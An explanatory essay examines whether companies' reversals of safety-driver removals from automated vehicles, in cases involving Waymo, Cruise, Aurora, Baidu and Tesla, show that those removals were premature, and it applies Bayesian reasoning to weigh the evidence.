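# Do reversals show that earlier safety-driver removals were premature?

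## What counts as a removal, a reversal and a premature decision

An automated vehicle drives itself using sensors and software, together called the automated driving system. Companies normally develop these vehicles with a safety driver on board, a trained person who watches the system and can take over at once. A removal is a company's decision, once it thinks the system is good enough, to run vehicles on public roads without that person. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was the first to do this in the United States, in Arizona in mid-October 2017, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Waymo First to Put Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Roads*. Cruise, Aurora and (on freeways only) Waymo have since reversed their removals by putting a person behind the wheel again.

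### What the safety driver does

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for automated vehicles, defines the safety driver's job in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. A "test driver" must sit in the driver's seat, hold the right class of licence, monitor both the road and the system, and be able to take physical control at any moment. An employee who rides in the back to reassure passengers is not a safety driver. *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), covers how safety drivers are selected, trained and periodically re-evaluated.

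A safety driver spends most of the job waiting, because the system is right nearly all the time, but has to notice when it is wrong. If the vehicle drifts toward a lane that cones have closed, for example, the driver brakes and steers away, and the company gets a record of a failure without a crash. A company that removes the driver therefore loses both a safeguard and a way to measure the system's failures.

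Removing the safety driver also changes what happens when the system fails. Instead of a person taking over, the system has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which the DMV defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. Stopping is not always harmless. When a power outage darkened San Francisco's traffic signals in December 2025, Waymo vehicles stopped on the roads (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026), where a safety driver could have driven on.

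### Why remote staff do not replace the driver

Driverless vehicles still get help from remote staff. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer specific requests from vehicles rather than watching them continuously, and the driving system can use or discard their advice. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has a similar arrangement. It told the US senator Edward Markey that its remote specialists cannot drive the truck at all, and that if nobody answers a request the truck should still be safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*).

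SAE (2021), the engineering body behind the standard levels of driving automation, distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. If a vehicle needs to pass an obstacle, a remote person who performs the manoeuvre is driving, while one who sends instructions that the vehicle carries out on its own is assisting. The distinction is slightly less clear at low speed. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies, found that Tesla's remote staff can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour. Some Waymo staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, though Waymo said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that this had never happened outside training.

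Neither arrangement covers the failures that a safety driver is there to catch. A remote assistant who responds to requests can help only with difficulties that the software has flagged. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it sends no request, but a safety driver can still see the cones. Remote advice can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the safety driver's work those staff now do. A vehicle with remote assistance and no safety driver still counts as driverless.

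### Reversal and the responses that resemble it

Marlow, an invented company, runs 300 driverless taxis in one city. One night four of them drive past a row of cones into a lane where a crew is laying asphalt. Nobody is hurt. Marlow's engineers find that the software treats cones lying on their sides as litter.

Marlow could choose a reversal, which means putting safety drivers back in vehicles that had been running without them. It could instead choose a domain restriction, which keeps the vehicles driverless but bars them from certain roads, places, hours or weather. For example, it could get the roadworks schedule from the city and keep its taxis off those streets. Or it could choose a grounding, which means taking the whole driverless fleet off the road, in this case all 300 taxis.

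It might also do none of these and instead send out new software overnight while the taxis keep working, which can legally be a recall. Smith (2024), in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, explains that a US manufacturer that finds an unreasonable safety risk must notify the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and correct the problem, and that the correction is a recall even if it is sent over the air. A headline about recalled robotaxis is therefore weak evidence that they stopped running. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its fleet over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections, but the cars stayed in service (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

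Finally, the regulator might suspend Marlow's permit before Marlow acts. The effect on the road depends on which legal permission the company loses. If Marlow loses only its driverless permit, it may continue with safety drivers, and the suspension has produced a reversal. If it loses all its permits, the result is a grounding. A recall can also lead to a suspension, since California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets the department immediately suspend the permit for vehicles with an open recall on their driving system.

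The fault is the same in every version of the story. Marlow's choice would depend on how many trained drivers it could find by morning, how quickly its engineers could fix the software and how worried the regulator was. These factors have little to do with whether Marlow was right to remove its drivers.

The DMV's options have changed, which complicates comparisons between cases. Until 28 April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly. Now it can also order a company to reduce its fleet, operate in a narrower domain, run shorter hours, or put a test driver or support person back in the vehicle. A fault that led to a suspension in 2023 might lead to a ban from certain roads today. The DMV can impose such limits immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue before an investigation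 is finished. Such an order is therefore based on a suspected risk and comes before the investigation's findings.

Real cases can also fall into more than one category. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred driverless Waymos from California's freeways after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, kept its cars driverless on surface streets and went on testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). This is a domain restriction for the taxi service but a reversal for the freeway testing. Anyone who tallies reversals has to decide which of the two to count, and the choice matters because there are so few cases.

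### Two senses of "premature"

People who call a removal premature may mean either of two things.

A removal is premature in process if the company decided on evidence that was inadequate at the time or that fell below the company's own stated criteria. An investigator can check this from documents that show what the company knew, what criteria it had set, and whether it waited until they were met. One such document is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. A removal can meet the legal minimum and still be premature. California now requires 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before a car may run without one, and twenty cars driving 80 miles a day would cover that in about a month.

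A removal is premature in risk if the true risk was above the acceptable level, whether or not anyone could have known. Documents cannot establish the true risk, because it is a fact about the vehicles and the roads. People also disagree about the acceptable level. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point but that companies wanting to expand should be "magnitudes safer". A removal could meet the human-driver standard and still be premature by the stricter one.

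A decision can be premature in either sense without being premature in the other, because a careless company may happen to have excellent cars and a careful one may miss a flaw that no reasonable test would have found.

Risk also differs from outcome, because chance affects whether a fleet has a crash. Suppose the acceptable rate is one serious crash per 10 million miles, and a fleet drives 2 million miles in its first year. If its risk is exactly at that rate, it has about an 18% chance of at least one serious crash that year. A fleet three times as dangerous has about a 55% chance of having none over the same distance. The table gives an invented case for each combination of process quality and luck in the outcome.

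| | Lucky outcome | Unlucky outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | A shuttle operator meets every criterion it wrote down, pays outside engineers to attack its safety case, and removes the drivers from 20 vans. Two years pass without a serious crash. | A second operator does the same. In the third week floodwater hides a collapsed kerb, a van tips and a passenger breaks an arm. The drivers come back. |
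| **Unsound process** | A start-up's own rule requires 100,000 miles without a necessary takeover. It has 60,000 when a trade fair approaches, and it removes the drivers anyway. Nothing goes wrong and nobody asks. | A taxi firm's logs show eleven takeovers for cyclists at dusk. Managers relabel them as "comfort" takeovers and remove the drivers. In the second month a taxi hits a cyclist at dusk. The drivers come back. |

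Both reversals are in the right-hand column, but only one followed a bad decision. The start-up's decision was also bad, but there will be no reversal to show this.

### Robustness

A decision to remove safety drivers can be right when it is made but wrong a year later if the fleet size, roads or software have changed. Its robustness is how much these could change before it stopped being right.

Fleet size matters even if the risk per mile stays the same, because some failures affect many vehicles at once. In a power outage, 500 stopped taxis can block a district and all request help from the same few remote assistants, whereas five would only be a nuisance. The type of road matters because a mistake that people would survive at 25 miles per hour may be fatal at 65. Reimer warns that Waymo's software is constantly changing, so the technology on the road now may differ from the technology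 that drove many of the recorded miles.

In California, a company with a deployment permit must apply to the DMV for an amendment before it moves to a new type of road or a new area, raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, adds a vehicle model or changes its operating hours. The DMV's list of amendments does not include adding more vehicles of the same model or installing new software. A company can therefore greatly change the conditions that justified removing its safety drivers and still not have to file an amendment.

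### Three decisions that people run together

"They took the drivers out too soon" can refer to three decisions, and a company makes each of them on different evidence.

A company bases its first removal of the safety driver on miles driven with one, plus simulation and closed-track tests. When it later expands the driverless fleet to more vehicles, faster roads or new cities, it also has driverless miles to go on, though these come from the old conditions. A third decision is whether to keep the driver out after a hazard becomes known. By then the company has seen the fault and must judge whether to trust the repair. Smith describes the options as disabling the feature, limiting it, or keeping it available until a fix is ready, and points out that over-the-air updates can shrink the time for that choice from weeks to seconds.

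Waymo's freeway trouble shows why the separation matters. The company removed its first drivers in Arizona in 2017. Its opening of California freeways to passengers in November 2025 was an expansion. In April 2026 six of its cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had mitigations in place. On 18 May seven more cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The November ban that followed is fairly strong evidence against the decision to return in June, when Waymo knew about the hazard and trusted the repair. It is weaker evidence against the 2025 expansion and almost no evidence about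 the 2017 decision to remove drivers from the minivans.

### Two simple answers

One simple answer is that a reversal proves the earlier removal was premature, because the company decided that its vehicles could operate without a safety driver and then put one back. The opposite answer is that a reversal shows only that the safeguards work, because the company monitored its fleet, found a problem and acted on it. On this view, a company that would never reverse a removal would be more worrying.

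Both have some appeal, but each gives the wrong result for at least one case in the table. Under the first, the shuttle operator whose van tipped over in the flood is at fault, and under the second, the taxi firm deserves credit for bringing back drivers it should never have removed.

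## The known reversals and what set them off

There is good evidence for three reversals, which have little in common. Waymo reversed course in 2018 and gave no public reason. Cruise did so after losing its driverless permits over an October 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a woman along a street. Aurora did so in May 2025 because a truck maker asked it to.

### Waymo in Arizona

Waymo first removed safety drivers from behind the wheel in October 2017, and for about a year it ran minivans in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with nobody in the driver's seat. In November 2018 The Information, a technology news site, reported that within the past month or so Waymo had put safety drivers back behind the wheel of its most advanced prototypes because of safety concerns. During the driverless year, those employees had generally still ridden in the car, in the passenger seat or the back.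 The prototypes also had easy conditions, running Waymo's most stable software and staying within about 60 square miles, roughly 5% of the Phoenix metropolitan area.

Waymo confirmed very little of this. Engadget's *Waymo reportedly returns safety drivers to its autonomous cars* relays the story without company confirmation. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, had said at a conference that month that the coming taxi service might open with a safety driver behind the wheel. His remark fits the report but concerns a future service, not the prototypes. The claim that Waymo returned safety drivers to its prototypes therefore rests on one news organisation's reporting.

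If the report is right, the concern was probably serious, because Waymo had a strong commercial reason not to put drivers back. It had only weeks left to meet its own deadline of opening a public service with fully automated cars by the end of 2018, and putting drivers back made that harder.

The concern itself is less clear. The Information's headline mentions incidents and "driver fatigue", and in June of that year a safety driver apparently fell asleep at the wheel of a Waymo minivan, accidentally switched off the driving software and crashed. According to Engadget, Waymo responded to the fatigue by adding co-drivers to daytime shifts and pointing cameras at drivers' faces. But tired safety drivers are no reason to put more people behind the wheel, so Waymo presumably had some doubt about the automated system too, though nobody has published a specific fault.

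### Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, but it hit her, then stopped.

The robotaxi then moved again because its software had classified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map data kept the software from detecting this. It drove forward with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Fortune (2024) gives the speed as roughly 7 miles per hour. The sequence of events comes from Cruise, which published the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired to find the cause.

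The pull-over is stronger evidence against removing the driver than the initial collision is. A safety driver might not have avoided a person thrown suddenly into the lane, and Cruise calls that collision unavoidable. But almost anyone in the driver's seat would have known that the car had just hit a woman and would have kept it still.

On 24 October California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. One stated reason was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when it met the department the morning after the crash. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and it interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that over 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the day after the crash. Cruise staff planned to play a 45-second video at the meetings and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections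 probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. A sceptical reader may discount this because Cruise paid for the investigation, but the firm also blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and called the suspension a self-inflicted wound. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* reports that some of the people briefing officials learned of the dragging only while watching the video with those officials.

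The suspension therefore resulted from both a fault in the driving system and a failure to tell the regulator about it. If Cruise had described the dragging clearly on 3 October, the DMV might still have suspended the permits, or it might have waited for a software fix. Nobody can say which, so the suspension is weaker evidence about the cars than the crash itself.

The DMV's order took away only the driverless permits. Cruise went further and grounded its whole fleet nationwide, including cars with safety drivers and cars driven by hand. In November it updated the software and filed a recall. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and in mid-December it laid off 24% of its staff.

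Cruise brought back safety drivers only in May 2024, when it began testing in Phoenix with people ready to take over. Its cars had been off the road for months, so this was a step up from no automated driving, and Fortune describes it as a step toward resuming driverless operations. Cruise never resumed them, because GM closed the robotaxi service in December 2024. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) traces the closure to the crash and the loss of the permit.

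### Aurora in Texas

Aurora reversed course less than three weeks after launching driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston on 27 April 2025. It announced the launch on 1 May, when the trucks had covered just over 1,200 miles without a driver. According to Aurora (2025), the launch followed more than four years of supervised hauls and three million automated miles. The company had also "closed" its safety case, meaning it considered the evidence complete.

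On 16 May Aurora announced that an observer, who had been riding in the back on some trips, would move to the driver's seat. Its chief executive wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) that PACCAR, which makes the trucks, had asked for this "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". Aurora had agreed because PACCAR was a long-time partner. Urmson was "confident this is not required to operate the truck safely", citing the nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind the safety case.

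Aurora's observer was close enough to a safety driver for the change to count as a reversal. The observer sat at the wheel and could intervene if needed, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025), though Urmson also wrote that the observer would not operate the truck, which would still pull itself over if necessary.

PACCAR has never given its side in public, but there are signs that the disagreement began before the launch. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* reported that someone had removed or covered the logo of Peterbilt, PACCAR's brand, on the truck in Aurora's launch photographs. In its launch announcement, Aurora said that it had validated and approved the truck for driverless use itself, and did not mention approval from PACCAR. On 14 May, two days before the reversal, Bleecker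 Street Research claimed that Aurora lacked PACCAR's permission to commercialise the trucks this way. Bleecker was a short seller that stood to gain if Aurora's shares fell, so its claim alone would be weak evidence. Aurora declined to comment.

If PACCAR did object before 27 April, Aurora's trucks may have done nothing on the road to cause the reversal. The question about the removal would then be whether Aurora should have launched over its supplier's objection, and the roughly 6,000 miles the trucks drove afterwards would not help answer it.

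In its explanation, Aurora also distinguishes the truck from the system that drives it, but driverless safety depends on both. A driverless truck needs backup braking, steering and power because nobody is on board to respond when a part fails, and Aurora lists these backups among the things that let its trucks run without a person. A prototype part might therefore be acceptable with a driver on board and unacceptable without one, even if the software is excellent. PACCAR and Aurora have not said which parts were at issue, so this possibility cannot be ruled out.

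The observer stayed for more than a year. Trucking Dive reported in late 2025 that Aurora had five driverless trucks and over 100,000 driverless miles, but was still waiting for a new fleet before it could run "without a partner requested observer". That fleet arrived on 22 July 2026. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) calls it a reboot and reports that the new trucks need no person in the cab, though a roadside specialist may ride in the back on longer routes. Aurora planned to have 200 of them by the end of the year.

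The new trucks are International tractors, not PACCAR's. According to CFi.CN's *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, PACCAR and Volvo were still working through approval for trucks without an observer. So Aurora removed the driver again by switching trucks. This somewhat supports Urmson's account, since a new tractor would not have fixed bad driving software. But the evidence is limited because Aurora had also changed the sensors and computer, and its system had by then driven nearly 440,000 miles that the company counts as driverless, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*.

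### The reversals compared

| Date | Operator | Driverless exposure before the reversal | Trigger | Who decided | Stated reason | Does the reason concern the driving system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2018 | Waymo | About a year, in part of the Phoenix area | Unclear; The Information mentions incidents and driver fatigue | Waymo | None in public; The Information reported safety concerns | Probably, but no specific fault is public |
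| Permits suspended October 2023; drivers back May 2024 | Cruise | A working driverless taxi fleet; Cruise's account of the crash gives no mileage | A robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise did not clearly tell officials | The DMV in California; Cruise elsewhere | DMV: partly the failure to disclose. Cruise: time to examine its processes and systems | Yes, along with the company's conduct |
| 16 May 2025 | Aurora | Over 6,000 miles in 19 days, starting with two trucks | A request from PACCAR | Aurora | Prototype parts in the truck | Not according to Aurora; the truck's backup systems may be involved |

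Only Cruise's row lists a published fault in the driving system. The public also learned the most about Cruise's case, because a regulator, a law firm and an engineering firm all examined the same few seconds of driving. Waymo and Aurora faced no comparable inquiry, so the lack of a known fault in their rows may mean either that there was none or that nobody outside the companies looked for one.

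### Cases left out of the table

The largest failure of a driverless fleet so far did not lead to a confirmed reversal. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of main roads across Wuhan. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a report written a hundred days later, gives the number as 80 to 100, while the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives at least 100. According to 凤凰网科技, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, and the system stopped them where they were. Other drivers ran into some of them from behind. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours while the car's emergency button and phone brought no effective help. Police reported no injuries.

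Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service the next day and parked the cars. Chinese authorities also suspended robotaxi authorisations, then restored them in July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). In August people in Wuhan could hail the cars again, but only in the outlying districts, away from the crowded centre. Baidu had still not published the details of the fault (FintecDaily, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026).

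A list of reversals includes Aurora's change of seat, which followed no known accident, but omits a night when a fleet blocked a city's ring roads. Safety drivers could have moved the stopped cars that night, as they could have in San Francisco's power outage. This is a problem for using reversals as a measure of bad removals.

Tesla is harder to classify. It opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a monitor in the front passenger seat, and on 22 January 2026 it began offering rides without one in "a few" cars, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports. Within days, video showed other Tesla cars, with monitors inside, following the unmonitored ones. Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* and Hurd's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* (2026) both describe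 this arrangement. Tesla had removed the monitor from the vehicle, and a person in the car behind cannot grab the wheel, but the company evidently still wanted someone watching from close by.

A press story then said that Tesla had quietly paused the unmonitored rides, leaving a monitor in every robotaxi. The story survives as a post on an investors' forum, *Tesla pauses operation of "unsupervised" robotaxis*. If true, this was a reversal within weeks of the removal, but Tesla has not confirmed it and a forum post is weak evidence, so it does not belong in the table. Any pause was temporary, since the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by 20 August, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

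Pony.ai, a Chinese-American developer, may also belong in the table. In late 2021, California's DMV suspended its permit for driverless testing after one of its cars hit a road divider in Fremont, but left its permit for testing with safety drivers in place. That is formally a reversal, though it is less certain that Pony.ai then sent the same cars out with drivers. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in November 2026 would also qualify if a change on one type of road counted as a reversal.

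### How many programmes never reversed

Three reversals would mean one thing if three companies had removed their drivers and another if a hundred had. At least seven operators have run vehicles on public roads without a safety driver. Waymo, Cruise and Aurora reversed. The other four have no confirmed reversal:

- Baidu had driven more than 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) fully driverless by mid-2026, according to FintecDaily.
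- Tesla passed one million miles without monitors by 3 September 2026, up from 380,000 in late July (James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).
- Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was expanding its service in September 2026, as was Tesla (Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*).
- Nuro removed the safety driver from the Lucid robotaxis it is testing with Uber in the San Francisco Bay Area on 24 November 2026 (GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026)).

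Kodiak, a truck developer, is a possible eighth. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that ten of its driverless trucks were working for Atlas Energy Solutions, but these haul sand in the Texas oilfields, largely on private roads. In July 2026, Volvo was still awaiting approval to run its automated trucks without an observer. Motional was still only planning to launch its fully driverless service in Las Vegas at the end of the year when ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported on it in January. The count also leaves out smaller operators in China and the United States, so the true number of removals is higher, and some of those operators may have reversed too.

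The high share of reversals, three out of seven, depends on which cases are included and how removals are counted. If the story about Tesla's pause is true, the share rises to four out of seven, and adding Pony.ai as well makes it five out of eight. If each new city counted as a separate removal, Waymo alone would make the denominator several times larger, and reversals would look rare.

The programmes have also had very different amounts of time to reverse. In early December 2026, Nuro's cars had been running without safety drivers for less than two weeks. Aurora had not reversed either at the same point after its own launch, but it did a week later. Nuro's lack of a reversal therefore means almost nothing yet, while Baidu's means more because its cars have driven a very long distance.

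Reversals do not seem to follow mileage, though. Aurora reversed after about 6,000 miles, while Baidu has not reversed after 150 million, even though its failure was worse. The difference has more to do with who had the power to object. Aurora depended on a supplier that wanted a person in the driver's seat, and could satisfy it by moving someone forward from the back of the cab. Baidu had to deal with a whole city's fleet and a communications fault that might stop all the cars at once if it recurred.

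### Reversals that nobody sees

The public knows about Waymo's 2018 reversal because a reporter found out. The company only had to move an employee from another seat to the driver's seat, within a few dozen square miles of Arizona, and passers-by would have had no reason to notice a minivan with someone at the wheel. Other companies may have done the same without a reporter finding out.

A reversal is even easier to hide in a mixed fleet. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that the company was starting with a few unmonitored cars among many monitored ones and would raise the proportion of unmonitored cars over time. Tesla could lower that proportion just as easily, and the total number of cars on the road would not change. A rider whose car arrived with a monitor could not tell that the same car had run without one the week before.

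Mileage figures can also hide a reversal, because the total can keep rising after it. Aurora had about 6,000 driverless miles when the observer moved to the front, and over 100,000 by late 2025, with the observer still required. More than nine-tenths of the miles it had called driverless by then came after the reversal. Aurora announced the change openly, and calling those later miles driverless is defensible if the observer never touched the controls.

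Some vehicles, such as Zoox's robotaxi and Tesla's Cybercab, cannot go through a reversal because they have no steering wheel or driver's seat. Their makers would have to respond to a serious fault in some other way. Reversals may therefore become rarer as such vehicles spread, even if companies remove drivers no more carefully than before.

A company may also close before it brings safety drivers back. If GM had shut Cruise in April 2024 rather than December, no Cruise car would have returned to the road with a safety driver after the crash. A strict list of reversals might then omit Cruise, even though the woman's injuries, the misclassified collision and the suspended permits would be the same.

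These gaps probably skew the list toward reversals that followed a public failure or dispute. A company cannot easily hide a crash or a suspended permit, but it can keep quiet about a worrying pattern that its engineers found in the logs. The list therefore probably includes too few cases in which a company caught a problem early and put the drivers back before anyone was hurt.

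## What a reversal can prove in principle

A reversal is more like a positive medical test than the verdict on the removal that both simple answers take it to be. A positive test makes disease more likely, and how much more depends on how often healthy people also test positive. Similarly, how strongly a reversal suggests that the removal was premature depends on how often companies reverse removals that were sound.

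### Bayes' rule applied to a reversal

Bayes' rule turns this idea into a calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives a version in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 30% probability means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The prior odds are the odds an observer gave to the removal being premature before hearing of the reversal, perhaps based on the test mileage and the safety case. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a reversal if the removal was premature divided by the probability of a reversal if it was sound. For a positive medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The posterior odds are the odds the observer should give to the removal being premature after hearing of the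 reversal.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a removal was premature in risk, and that within two years companies reverse 60% of premature removals and 20% of sound ones. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so a reversal raises the odds that the removal was premature from 0.43 to 1.29, and the probability from 30% to 56%.

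Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 removals, 30 are premature, and companies reverse 18 of them. The other 70 are sound, and companies reverse 14. So 18 of the 32 reversals, or 56%, follow a premature removal. Of the 68 removals that companies don't reverse, 12 are premature, so the absence of a reversal lowers the probability that a removal was premature from 30% to 18%.

People with different priors can agree on the likelihood ratio and still reach different conclusions. With a ratio of 3, a regulator who began at 10% should move to 25%, and a critic who began at 60% should move to 82%.

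The ratio also depends on the operator's habits. The table keeps the 30% prior and varies only how often the operator reverses.

| Operator (illustrative) | Reverses premature removals | Reverses sound removals | Probability of premature after a reversal | Probability of premature with no reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| Reverses readily | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
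| Nearly always responds in other ways | 10% | 5% | 46% | 29% |

An operator that puts drivers back at the first sign of trouble will often do so when its cars are fine, so its reversals are only weak evidence that it removed drivers too early. If it never reverses, that is quite reassuring. When an operator nearly always responds to trouble in other ways, the absence of a reversal lowers the probability that the removal was premature only from 30% to 29%. Waymo's June 2026 recall of nearly 4,000 robotaxis is an example of another kind of response (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

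The case record can't supply real values for the two reversal rates, because estimating them separately would require knowing which removals were premature, and that is the question at issue. With the middling operator's numbers, companies would reverse 32% of all removals. That roughly fits the record, since three of the seven known operators have reversed. But many other pairs of rates would fit as well, including pairs in which companies reverse sound and premature removals equally often and a reversal is no evidence that the removal was premature. The calculation is still useful because it shows what to look for in a case, namely facts that would be more probable after a premature removal than after a sound one.

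A reversal is even weaker evidence that a removal was premature in process. Suppose half of the removals made on inadequate evidence are too risky, compared with a fifth of those made on adequate evidence. If companies reverse 60% of the risky removals and 20% of the others, they reverse 40% of the removals made on inadequate evidence and 28% of those made on adequate evidence, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

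### What weakens the inference

A labour agreement or an insurance dispute could put a safety driver back in a vehicle that drives very well. Suppose such events independently affect one fleet in five, whether or not its removal was sound. The chance of a reversal then rises to 68% for premature removals and 36% for sound ones. An observer who doesn't know the cause of a reversal should raise the probability that the removal was premature from 30% to only 45%, and one who knows that the cause was irrelevant to safety should stay at 30%. Aurora's reversal is hard to classify because PACCAR's concern about prototype parts may or may not have involved the truck's backup systems.

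When a regulator or partner demands the reversal, its strength as evidence depends on what that party knew and what it stood to lose. A regulator that has studied the crash video and the vehicle's logs may have better evidence than the public. A regulator that acts on a suspected hazard before investigating has less evidence. A regulator may also be punishing something other than unsafe driving, as the DMV partly was when it suspended Cruise's permits over disclosure. A truck maker might reasonably object to a risk that the public would accept, because it could share the blame for a crash while earning little from each driverless mile.

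The standard of acceptable risk can also change. Suppose a city tolerates one serious crash per 10 million miles when a company removes its safety drivers, then tightens the limit to one per 50 million after another operator has a bad year. A fleet with one per 20 million met the old standard but fails the new one, even though its driving hasn't changed. If the company brings the drivers back in response to the new standard, the reversal is hardly evidence that it violated the old one.

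A reversal may also result from new software, new roads or a larger fleet introduced after the original decision. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculated how much further driving a mishap-free record supports. In one of their examples, the company starts about 92% confident that the system has no dangerous faults. Each stretch of mishap-free driving then supports 95% confidence that the next stretch, up to five times as long, will also be free of mishaps. A fleet of constant size that has run for two months without a mishap can therefore run for another ten with 95% confidence that none will occur.

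A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If vehicles join at a steady rate, a clean year supports confidence in only about another year and a half. If the company doubles that rate after five clean years, the further period it can be confident about drops from roughly 7.2 years to 5.8. The evidence for a removal could therefore be adequate for the planned fleet but become inadequate if a second factory makes the fleet grow faster.

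Bishop and colleagues think that high confidence in a faultless system is plausible for a vehicle in a mine or factory, but not for a car on public roads, where the simple version of their method works only for a short early period. The method also assumes a constant chance of a mishap per trip, which a software update can change. Miles driven before the update still count as evidence if the company can show that the update made the cars no worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes more recent work on that problem, including work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. Without an argument that the update made the cars no worse, a reversal may show that the removal was not very robust but leave open whether it was right at the time.

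### What strengthens it

A reversal bears on the earlier removal mainly when the fault behind it was already present in the first driverless release. Engineers can often check this by running the old software in simulation on the scene that caused the trouble. If Marlow's first driverless version also mistook fallen cones for litter, its taxis carried that risk from the first day. If the error arrived with last month's update, it has little bearing on the removal. Because every driving system has faults, whether an original one made the removal premature depends on how often the situation comes up and how badly it can end.

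If a company had already recorded a hazard, the record is mainly evidence about how it decided to remove the safety drivers. The taxi firm that relabelled its takeovers for cyclists at dusk knew of the danger, and those records make its decision look worse after the later crash. But a long hazard log lists nearly everything that could go wrong, so an investigator should check how seriously engineers rated the hazard, what they did about it and whether the managers who approved the removal saw the entry.

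It also matters whether a safety driver would have prevented the failure. A crash that would have happened even with a driver is evidence about the automated system but hardly about the decision to remove the driver. In the San Francisco crash, only the dragging clearly counts against the removal. A fair comparison also has to include the harm that safety drivers cause, as in Waymo's 2018 crash, when the driver was apparently asleep.

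A reversal is also stronger evidence when it is harder for the company to make. A company might put drivers back for almost any reason when doing so is easy. Waymo's reported reversal in 2018 conflicted with its own launch deadline, so it deserves a higher likelihood ratio, although the reason for it remains unknown.

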